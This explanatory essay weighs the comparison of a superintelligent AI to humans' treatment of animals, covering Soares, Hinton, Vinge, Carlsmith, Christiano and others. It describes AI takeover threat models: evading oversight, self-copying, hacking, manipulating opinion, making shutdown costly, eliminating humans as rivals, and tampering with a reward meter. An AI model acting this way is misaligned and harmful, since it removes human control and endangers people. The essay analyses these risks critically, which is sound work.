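# Could a superintelligent AI treat humans as humans treat animals? The credibility of the worst case and how forecasters should present it

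## Where the comparison with animals comes from and what it covers

Writers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger with a comparison to animals. Humans are more intelligent than ants, chickens and gorillas, whose fate now depends largely on what humans want. These writers argue that if engineers build a machine that surpasses humans by a similar margin, humans could end up in the animals' position. They worry about a machine that has other priorities and gives people roughly the consideration that a road crew gives an anthill. Hardly any of them have a hateful machine in mind.

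The comparison raises the questions of whether such an outcome is credible and how people who take it seriously should talk about it. Its credibility depends on how much an analogy can prove, whether a machine that doesn't care about humans would leave them alone anyway, and how existing AI systems behave. As for how to talk about it, describing a possibility, giving it a probability and predicting it are different things, and people constantly confuse them when discussing AI in public. Both questions are hard to answer while "like animals" stays vague, because people treat animals in many ways, some much worse than others.

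### Soares and Hinton in the autumn of 2026

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a broadcast interview, he described a future in which AI ends up "treating humans like we treat any other animal". Lindsey Soffes quoted the remark in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article published by the animal-rights group Rise for Animals on 1 October 2026. By her account, Soares meant that AI would gather power, use up resources that people need and leave the world uninhabitable for them, with only the excuse that it was "nothing personal".

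One of the news anchors interviewing him gave her own example. When she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison to keep others from following. She has nothing against the ant; she just doesn't want it there. She expected a more intelligent AI to reason about her the same way.

Soares had explained the idea a few weeks earlier, in a long conversation with the commentator Tucker Carlson that aired on 11 September. According to *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026), Secondo Piano News' Italian translation of the transcript, he thinks that if people race to build machines far smarter than themselves without understanding what they are doing, the machines will most likely slip out of control and do what they want. Humanity would then die out as a side effect, much as human activity wiped out many animal species without anyone hating them.

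Geoffrey Hinton has made the comparison using chickens. He is a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he told the audience that people think they are smarter than chickens and therefore see no reason to give them rights. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he then paused and left the audience to work out what this implied for humans and AI.

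The remark has some background. Hinton had just told the British newspaper The Telegraph that people tend to assume intelligence confers rights, a comment that appears in Darik News' *Страхувам се за децата си*, a Bulgarian report on the interview. He was talking there about machines that might be more intelligent than their makers and still have fewer rights. With the chickens he turned the same assumption on humans, who may soon no longer be at the top of the ranking. (On stage he also doubted that intelligence should settle anyone's rights in the first place.)

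Soares and Hinton both arrive at the same practical problem, which is how to make AI care about people. Soares says that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people at all. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) quotes Hinton telling The Telegraph that "we should make them so they really care about us", and that humanity is "toast" otherwise. In Tenerife, he offered a mother and her baby as the model he hopes for. The mother is far more capable, yet the baby's cry can determine what she does, and she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that makes her respond, even when she would rather sleep. IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable method for building an AI with anything like that instinct.

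### The vocabulary of the warnings

One imaginary case can illustrate most of these writers' terms. Suppose a power company gives an AI control of its whole grid and asks it to make electricity cheap.

The AI is a superintelligence if it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and research. It designs better turbines than the company's engineers and out-argues the company's lawyers. Soares uses the word in nearly this sense. The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* summarises his subject as machines smarter than any human across all mental tasks.

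The AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The company wanted cheap power for its customers, but training could produce a system that tries to get a low reading on a cost meter by any means.

Indifference means giving human interests no weight, which is different from wishing humans harm. An indifferent AI that runs a power grid and needs cooling water takes a river's water without considering that a town drinks from it. The townspeople are expendable to such an AI, meaning that it accepts their loss whenever this serves its other goals.

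Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. If an AI system kept a town's water and lights running, but nobody could ever again switch it off or overrule it, the residents would be disempowered even though they were alive and comfortable.

Two more ideas, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, explain why someone might expect an AI to cause harm even if nobody built it to be hostile. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The grid AI could be intelligent enough to make major discoveries in physics and still have no goal except a low meter reading, since becoming smarter would make it better at lowering the reading without giving it a reason to adopt a nobler goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an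 agent the same reasons to gain resources and to keep others from stopping it. An AI whose goal is a low meter reading and an AI whose goal is to prove theorems would both benefit from more computers, and both would fail if somebody shut them down.

Soares's account of how things go wrong relies heavily on instrumental convergence. The Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, in *Nustojau taupyti pensijai*, reports the sequence he described in October 2026. A sufficiently capable AI acquires goals that conflict with humanity's, evades oversight, improves itself and builds the automated infrastructure it needs to run without people. It could then remake the planet to suit its goals, possibly leaving it unfit for human life. The AI doesn't need any particular goal, or any view about humans, for this to happen. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*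 (2026) quotes Soares as saying "I don't think it's inevitable" in the same interview, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems.

### From Vinge's essay to Sutskever's highway

The comparison predates computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in which he supposed that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought humans might be rather well off under this arrangement.

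Much of the modern version of the comparison already appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Soares has read Vinge's fiction, and in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares* he names *A Fire Upon the Deep* as one of his favourite books.

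Vinge started from an argument the mathematician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. A machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

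Further on, Vinge asked how bad the period after humans might be. He named extinction as one possibility but added that it "may not be the scariest possibility", and he asked readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals". In his next sentence he called some of the crude physical abuses implausible, so he was not suggesting that humans would face farms and slaughterhouses.

Vinge went on to describe a world run by superhuman minds that would still have plenty of jobs for minds of roughly human ability, as components inside larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like but have a one-sided dedication to their task that would count as madness in a person. He wrote that perhaps none of these minds would be flesh-and-blood humans, though they might be the closest thing to humans still around. His essay therefore supports the claim that some outcomes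 could be worse than extinction, but gives little support to the claim that machines would farm people. Vinge also acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" when picturing the months after superhuman intelligence arrives.

Later writers made the comparison plainer and dropped the talk of fates worse than death. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), used the name "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said in the documentary *iHuman* (2019) that people are fond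 of animals but don't ask their permission when they want to build a highway between two cities.

In some of this literature's comparisons, the AI is the animal and the human is the keeper who has misjudged it. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, described being bitten by his pet rabbit and needing only a bandage, and pointed out that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets that they can physically restrain, and he compared living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. Hinton often compares AI to a tiger cub, and in Tenerife he said that getting rid of it is not an option because AI offers too many benefits. At the festival he also said, as ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports, that AI will come to grasp things people never can, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. That claim is about the limits of human understanding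 and doesn't address how AI would behave towards people who don't understand it.

### Five ways of treating an animal

The same person may dote on a dog, eat a pig, poison a rat and never think about deer. Saying that an AI might treat humans "like animals" could therefore mean at least five things.

Displacement occurs when an agent takes what other beings live on because it wants the thing for itself. The standard animal case is habitat loss. A farmer who clears a forest wants the field and doesn't intend the deaths of the forest's animals. Horses are a different case because they lost their work rather than their land. Cars and tractors did that work more cheaply, owners stopped breeding horses, and within a few decades most of the working horses in industrial countries were gone. The human counterpart of habitat loss is an AI that covers the land with power plants and data centres until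 too little is left for food. The counterpart of the horses is an economy that AI systems run for their own purposes, in which people can earn nothing by working. 24 Chasa's *Експерт по AI спря да спестява за пенсия*, a Bulgarian report on Soares's October interview, describes his main worry in these terms: once AI runs its own automated economy, people become superfluous or an obstacle.

In elimination, the agent acts against the beings themselves because their presence is a nuisance or a threat, as people do with rats in a granary and as the news anchor did with her ants. An AI might kill people because they could switch it off or build a second AI to compete with it. As with the forest, this doesn't require hatred, but here the deaths are the purpose of the act. A displaced population may survive in places the other party doesn't want, whereas an agent bent on extermination would search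 those places too.

Exploitation means keeping beings alive for what one can get from them, as people keep livestock for meat, milk and eggs, and laboratory animals for data. The human counterparts would be forced labour and involuntary experiments, or the "human farming" that Rise for Animals fears. If human-like digital minds count as human, Vinge's minds inside machines belong in this category too.

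Pets and animals in good zoos live in captivity with care. They get food, medicine and often affection, but humans decide where they live, whether they breed and sometimes when they die. People kept this way by an AI might be healthier and richer than anyone alive today, but the AI would make every important decision for them.

Humans tolerate wildlife they have no use for, such as most fish in the deep sea. They neither look after these animals nor bother them. An AI might likewise pursue its goals elsewhere and leave people alone. But humans leave wild animals alone only until they find something valuable, such as oil, where the animals live, and people tolerated by an AI would have no firmer guarantee.

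| Outcome | Do humans die? | Do they suffer? | Do they lose control of their future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Many or all, as a side effect | Probably, as conditions worsen | Yes |
| Elimination | Yes, by intent | Perhaps only briefly | Yes |
| Exploitation | Individuals do; the species survives | Yes, possibly for generations | Yes |
| Captivity with care | Not before their time, if the keeper is kind | Little, at least physically | Yes |
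| Toleration | Not through the AI's actions | About as much as they do now | Largely: they run their own affairs for as long as the AI allows it |

The last column hardly varies because all five outcomes involve disempowerment, which is the only thing the gorilla comparison is directly about. Someone can accept everything Bostrom and Russell say about gorillas and still not know whether to expect humans to be massacred or kept in comfortable captivity.

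### Which outcome is the worst

A worst case is the most harmful outcome in a stated set, however likely or unlikely it is. Which of the five outcomes is the worst case therefore depends heavily on which harms one considers greatest.

Someone who cares most about deaths, or about the survival of the species, will rank elimination as worst, along with any displacement that continues until no humans are left. On that measure exploitation looks almost like success, since chickens far outnumber the birds of any wild species entirely because they are useful to humans. Someone who cares most about suffering will find this absurd and rank exploitation as worst, because the suffering in an extinction at least ends. Vinge leaned this way when he wrote that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and Soffes says the same of human farming. Someone who cares most about humanity making its own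 decisions may find a permanent zoo nearly as bad as extinction, because in both cases humans stop shaping their own history.

Captivity with care divides people the most. A reader who values self-government will call it a catastrophe, but Vinge, in the shorter version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), listed something close to it among his "most extravagant hopes". In his version, people who stayed as they were would be treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby is harder to place and may not belong among the five. The mother decides nearly everything, as a keeper does, but the baby's cry influences her in a way that few animals can influence humans, and the baby will grow up.

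A warning that AI could bring about "the worst" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which outcome they mean. The animal used in the comparison is a poor guide to that outcome. Hinton used chickens to make a point about rights and, as far as the reports show, said nothing about machines farming people, even though chickens bring factory farms to mind.

### Displacement and "human farming"

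Most of the well-known warnings concern displacement. Sutskever's highway is a clear example. In both the broadcast remark and the conversation with Carlson, Soares also describes a future in which humans die because something else has taken over what they lived on. He acknowledges that people might become an obstacle, which is closer to elimination, but he more often describes their deaths as a side effect.

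Soffes's article covers three of the outcomes in a few paragraphs. It starts with Soares on displacement, then turns to the anchor's ant, which is an example of elimination, and then to farming, in a world where AI breeds, holds, uses and slaughters humans as commodities. Soffes then writes that AI experts have named, among the worst cases for humanity, the same treatment that people defend as acceptable for animals. That is fair for displacement, but the Soares interview doesn't support it for farming, because nothing the article quotes from him mentions farming.

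Soffes offers two arguments of her own for the further step. The first is that AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of the assumption that less intelligent beings are available for use, and they could extend that assumption to humans. The second is that AI already runs some farms, where, according to a documentary she quotes, it both feeds and slaughters the animals. The first argument proposes a mechanism, and experiments can test whether current systems have learned such a ranking. The second is much weaker, because an automated farm shows only that a machine can raise and kill animals for an owner who wants meat, not what a machine with its own goals would want from a human body.

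The claim that an AI would farm humans assumes more than the claim that it would displace them. Displacement requires the AI to want land, energy or materials and give no weight to the people who depend on them. Farming also requires it to have a use for living humans that justifies the resources needed to feed and guard them, even though a machine might do the same job. In Soares's scenario, by contrast, people are in danger because the AI no longer needs them. Similarly, once tractors could do the ploughing, hardly anyone kept breeding horses for it.

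## What the comparison with animals does and does not prove

Anyone who wants to turn the comparison with gorillas into an argument needs four premises:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will become more intelligent than humans.
3. Greater intelligence will bring control again, so AI will come to control the fate of humans.
4. The AI in control will not give human interests enough weight.

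Even if the first three premises are true, they only show that humanity's future would depend on what AI systems choose. Gorillas depend on humans in this way, and so did passenger pigeons. People hunted the passenger pigeon to extinction, whereas mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because governments and conservationists decided to protect them. The gap in intelligence was enormous in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Some people will count dependence as a catastrophe in itself, but anyone who predicts deaths or suffering also needs the fourth premise.

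Short versions of the argument tend to omit that premise. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell's version, in which gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay that opens his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduces the argument to the single premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He concludes "That's scary", and immediately adds that the logic is very far from airtight.

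In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument and sets out more of its steps. He adds that the AIs would have to be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, since a system that only answers questions doesn't take control of anything by itself. He also lists the conflict between their goals and ours as a separate step that needs its own defence.

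*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning, also separates the two ideas. Four speakers, in six chains, argued from the intelligence gap that people can't control or bargain with a far more capable AI and that this imbalance exposes them to abuse. Twelve speakers, in fourteen chains, argued that most possible goals have no place for humans and that a capable AI would therefore push humans aside. To the debaters' credit, more of them made the second argument, which is more complete because it explains why an AI would harm people and not only why they would be exposed to harm.

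### How humans came to control other species

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and fairly often kill them. Its author knew of no general pattern of smarter animals ruling the less smart ones around them. Humans appear to be the only species whose intelligence may have given it control over others.

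One explanation for the exception is culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes humans as a cultural species and says the interaction of genes and culture has driven their evolution for over a million years. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, notes that one person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Vinding (2020) writes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can beat them at some video games. People stand apart because they learn language, learn from one another and cooperate, so each generation starts with the inventions of the last.

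The dates fit this explanation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. A reader of the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who thinks the growth of human power since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from an increase in innate intelligence.

So the first premise is wrong if "intelligence" means what a single brain can do alone. A better version is that humans control other species because human minds can accumulate knowledge and organise in large numbers. This version offers only limited reassurance about AI. Developers train an AI on a large part of what people have written, so it wouldn't be in the position of Carlsmith's uneducated human. Carlsmith also points out that non-human agents can form groups and invent technology too.

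Vinding draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that gaining symbolic language and cumulative technology was a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. An AI could improve on human science, but people would still have science, whereas chimpanzees have none. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. This is a good answer to Hinton's remark about rats and prime numbers, because people already know enough physics, economics and game theory to work out a fair amount about minds more capable than their own.

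It is a much weaker answer to the worry about control, as one of Vinding's own examples shows. In chess, the Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. An early beginner has a rating of around 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and by the estimates Vinding cites, the best possible machine would reach about 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent wins only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so Carlsen would lose almost every game to such a machine, even though he might understand afterwards exactly why he lost.

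### What "intelligence" has to mean

*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay published in the newsletter Notes from the Circus in September 2026, complains about podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has established what intelligence is. Careful definitions exist, but they differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, whereas Bostrom defines it roughly as the ability to find means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a system might do that without acquiring new skills efficiently. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, calling superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work.

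The best reply is to drop the word "intelligence", because the argument only needs AI that can plan, persuade and invent better than people can, and researchers can test these abilities one at a time. Carlsmith similarly tells readers who dislike the term to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing. He also notes that one thing can be better than another overall even when the comparison has many dimensions, as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) considers the view that intelligence is just a messy collection of tricks, each good for one kind of task, and answers that a machine that mastered the human collection would still be dangerous.

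Dropping the word "intelligence" also prevents confusion between two of its meanings. In the comments on Ngo's report, a reader quotes the AI researcher Shane Legg's well-known definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In that sense, greater intelligence brings greater power almost by definition, because resistance from people is one more feature of the environment. But then a high score on a mathematics test is poor evidence that a machine is more intelligent than people. If intelligence means doing well on such tests, the evidence is easy to get, but it doesn't show who would control whom. A speaker who uses the test-score meaning to show that AI is overtaking humans, and Legg's meaning to show that it will then control them, hasn't connected the two claims. Carlsmith avoids the problem by saying that he doesn't mean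 "achieving objectives".

There is no obvious reason for AI to stop near the human level at planning, persuading and inventing. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, adds the birth canal as a limit, since evolution could widen it only so far before it interfered with walking. *The Problem* notes that an AI, by contrast, can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

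Progress through the human range can also be quick. According to MIRI, AI went within a year from never having won a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Chess computers needed more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion, by Vinding's account, but that is a much wider range of skill, so the two figures are closer than they seem. Board games also have clear rules and an unambiguous winner, unlike running a country or a laboratory. These cases make it plausible that AI will pass people at the abilities that matter, but they don't show when.

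### Permits, courts and the off switch

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objects to the assumption that intelligence brings control. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a CNA commentary from September 2026, he discusses Bostrom's story in which an AI built to make paperclips converts the whole planet into them. Walsh says the story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that paperclip factories would need planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, as people increasingly do with data centres. His objection is also supported by the fact that brilliant people seldom run the world.

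Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical review, reconstruct a broader version that they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Before a superintelligence could wipe people out, humanity would have to pass several points at which it could still stop. It would have to build the thing, give up control of the resources the AI runs on, create a fully automated economy and let the AI near weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. The review draws on Blake Richards and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that AI would have a reason to preserve people because it depends on them as people depend on plants for oxygen. It also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (He has since come to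 see AI as an existential threat, mainly because of malicious users.)

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone.

Some of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it proves less than the review needs. An AI that is more persuasive than any human will win more arguments than a human would, but it may still fail to persuade a particular judge or general. The more intelligent side also doesn't win every kind of contest. One reader of the forum post about chimpanzees gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly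 committed to going straight can beat a far more intelligent opponent, whose best remaining move is to swerve. Humans could sometimes hold out against a superintelligence in this way, if their threats were credible and the AI had something to lose.

Speed and copying are better grounds for doubting that friction would be enough. Carlsmith notes that computer chips run at roughly ten million times the rate at which neurons fire. This is a fact about components and doesn't mean that an AI would think ten million times faster, but MIRI points out that existing systems already write text and code orders of magnitude faster than people do. An opponent that can do months of planning overnight would have a large advantage in a two-year court case. (Speed would help it much less with pouring concrete or growing cells.)

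An AI's ability to copy itself may matter more. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as another reader of the forum post observes, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. If human power comes from accumulated knowledge and large-scale cooperation, as Henrich's work suggests, an AI that can run as thousands of copies with the same knowledge has what made humans powerful. So the objection that weakens the first premise makes the third more plausible.

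The AI might not have to fight for power. Walsh pictures it as an outsider applying for permits, but an AI that runs a company's operations would have that company's money and lawyers behind it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases an interview in which Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, described a not-too-distant future where chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. Courts and planning offices restrain an AI only while the people who work there can understand what it is doing and are willing to refuse. The AI's dependence on human workers protects people only until it has an automated economy, which Soares expects it to build before it turns on anyone.

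Friction is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine would take over the world in a weekend, but a much weaker reason to think that people would stay in control for several decades if handing over the next decision were always profitable.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Hinton's short case for the third premise. He says that when the less intelligent party has tried to control the more intelligent one, it has not had "a good track record". He now hopes for an exception like that of a baby and its mother. But a baby has power over its mother only because she cares about it, so his exception depends on what the stronger party wants.

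### Humans get to build the AI

Carlsmith thinks his point about mice matters less than humans' ability to control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, and Russell says in the passage about gorillas that their ancestors produced the human lineage "accidentally, to be sure". In the later essay, where he tries out a comparison with aliens on their way to Earth, Carlsmith writes that "we get to build the aliens in question".

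Natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, which plausibly explains why evolved creatures are often selfish and hungry for dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, reports that optimists think the analogy fails here because engineers don't have to give a machine those drives. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues instead that evolutionary pressures will also act on AI systems and could make them selfish whatever their designers wanted.

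The usual reply to the optimists is that training can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior. Developers don't write goals into a modern AI system. They give a neural network an enormous number of examples and tasks, score its responses, and let an algorithm adjust the network's internal numbers until the responses score better. The score depends only on what the network does. In the previous section's example of an AI that runs a power grid, a system whose goal is cheap electricity for customers behaves the same way as one whose goal is a low reading on the cost meter, as long as the meter is accurate, so both get the same score. The difference would appear only when the AI got a chance to tamper with the meter.

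Evolution is an awkward precedent for shaping an AI's goals through training. Natural selection favoured whatever led human ancestors to leave more descendants, yet humans use contraception. Carlsmith calls such comparisons "somewhat sobering", and says it is a substantially further question whether people will have adequate control over training. Ngo is more pessimistic. He concludes in *AGI safety from first principles* that the tools for shaping AIs' goals "are inadequate", so we should expect misaligned goals by default.

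People could also use their control to build nothing dangerous in the first place, which is what the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends. Swoboda and colleagues consider this the most promising checkpoint, but they see two obstacles. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, even though new abilities have often surprised them and they understand little of what happens inside their models. They would also have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, not a single leading lab joined it. (By September 2026, Walsh could at least report "lots of talk about slowing down AI research".)

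The reply shows that building the AI doesn't guarantee control over its goals. It falls well short of showing that the AI would give people too little weight, because an unreliable method can still succeed sometimes or partly. Nobody can work out from the fate of the gorillas how often training would fail, or whether the failures would be trivial or lethal. Experiments on current systems provide more direct evidence. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* adds that even a coherent account of a goal-directed machine doesn't establish that any particular model has a stable objective that it would pursue as circumstances change. Carlsmith calls building agents much more intelligent than humans "playing with fire", which seems about right, since the risk is a good reason to stop whether or not anyone can predict a disaster.

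### Judging the analogy by its causes

Whether an analogy is good has little to do with whether the two things look alike, so critics who object that an AI is not an animal have not refuted the comparison. The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) give the example of a dishwasher, which may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar.

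Some analogies support confident predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes how engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from a model that uses flowing fluid. The equations for the fluid and for a twisted piece of metal are similar, even though the two look nothing alike. Other analogies only suggest a question worth investigating. The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general formula separates good analogies from bad ones. In his view, which Bartha (2020) discusses in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, a particular fact about the subject supports each inference by analogy.

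Evaluating the comparison with animals requires looking at the causes of their situation. Some causes explain why humans gained control of animals, and others explain why humans treat them as they do.

| Cause in the animal case | What it explains | Does it recur with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans plan and invent better | Control | Yes, if AI comes to exceed people at this |
| Humans pool knowledge and act in large groups | Control | Probably: AI learns from human writing and can run as many copies |
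| Animals hold no offices and no off switches | Control | Not at first, but people may give theirs up |
| Animals had no part in shaping human motives | Treatment | No: people train the AI, though unreliably |
| Humans evolved to eat meat and compete for dominance | Treatment | Not directly, though competition between AI systems might have a similar effect |
| Humans want the land that animals live on | Treatment | Possibly: machines need land and energy too |

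The analogy is a fairly good argument that people could lose control. The main causes of human control over animals would probably be present again if people keep handing over authority to AI. But the analogy rests on a single case, so it can't support much confidence about how quickly or completely control would pass.

The comparison with animals is a poor argument that AI would treat people badly. Slaughterhouses exist mostly for reasons specific to humans, who like the taste of meat and have never been accountable to the animals they kill. Only competition for land and energy might carry over to AI without much change. But the claim that an AI would want land and energy comes from instrumental convergence, and it would be just as strong if no human had ever harmed an animal.

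## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave humans alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a short post on the online forum LessWrong, Soares considers only an AI that is truly indifferent to humans, and he thinks it would have more than enough reasons to kill everyone. He is responding to the hope that an AI that wants matter and energy might have no reason to take them from people, since nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system is outside Earth.

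One reason an indifferent superintelligence might kill humans is that living things contain energy. Soares says it would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun has more, as long as it gained more energy than it spent collecting it. Even if it left people's bodies alone, it would eventually want all of the Sun's light. It could get this by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, and Earth would freeze outside the shell.

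Humans could also threaten the AI because, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another that might be able to fight the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them all for signs of a rival project.

Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that people don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows might collapse as the number of horses did. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them, but Soares doesn't think anybody knows how to build one.

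The argument that an AI would burn the biosphere for fuel is much weaker than the others. Soares estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and the AI could burn it only once.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance closer to 50 per cent than 99. He first objected that Soares hadn't given any quantities. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

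Christiano argued that even a very faint preference for keeping humans alive would lead an AI to spare them, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds anyone has examined, and Christiano puts their kindness at more than one part in a million. He found it odd to be confident that AI systems would have a million times less.

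An AI with no kindness might still spare people out of self-interest. It might one day meet aliens who care what happens to humans and would give it something in return for keeping them alive. It might also be in a simulation run by a more powerful civilisation, which could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule this out might leave people alone as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources.

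Soares is dismissive of these ideas. He accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but argues that the buyers would have to want humans in particular, out of everything they could spend their wealth on. He adds that people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't wondering whether aliens might pay it to put them in a zoo. That is a fair account of what people are asking, but it doesn't answer Christiano, because if sparing humans costs almost nothing, a buyer with only a slight interest in them could pay for it.

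Soares and Christiano disagree less than it first seemed. Soares added a line to the top of his post saying that it was only about a truly indifferent AI, and repeated that he hadn't tried to show there that AI would be indifferent. Christiano agrees that such an AI might kill people for resources, but he considers this less likely than several other routes to mass death. AIs at war with one another might take whatever they need to win. A still fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of beating them. Or an AI might want something specific that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

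They also use the word "kill" differently. If an AI replaced humanity with a copy improved to suit its own preferences, Soares would say the AI had killed everyone.

### What sparing Earth would cost

The long-run price is easy to work out. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so by the time it reaches Earth's orbit it covers a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun, about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth blocks a disc of that light with a radius of about 6.37 × 10⁶ metres. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

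πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to everything it could do with the Sun's whole output, and a much smaller value to human survival. If that smaller value is more than 0.00000000045, the AI does better by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth.

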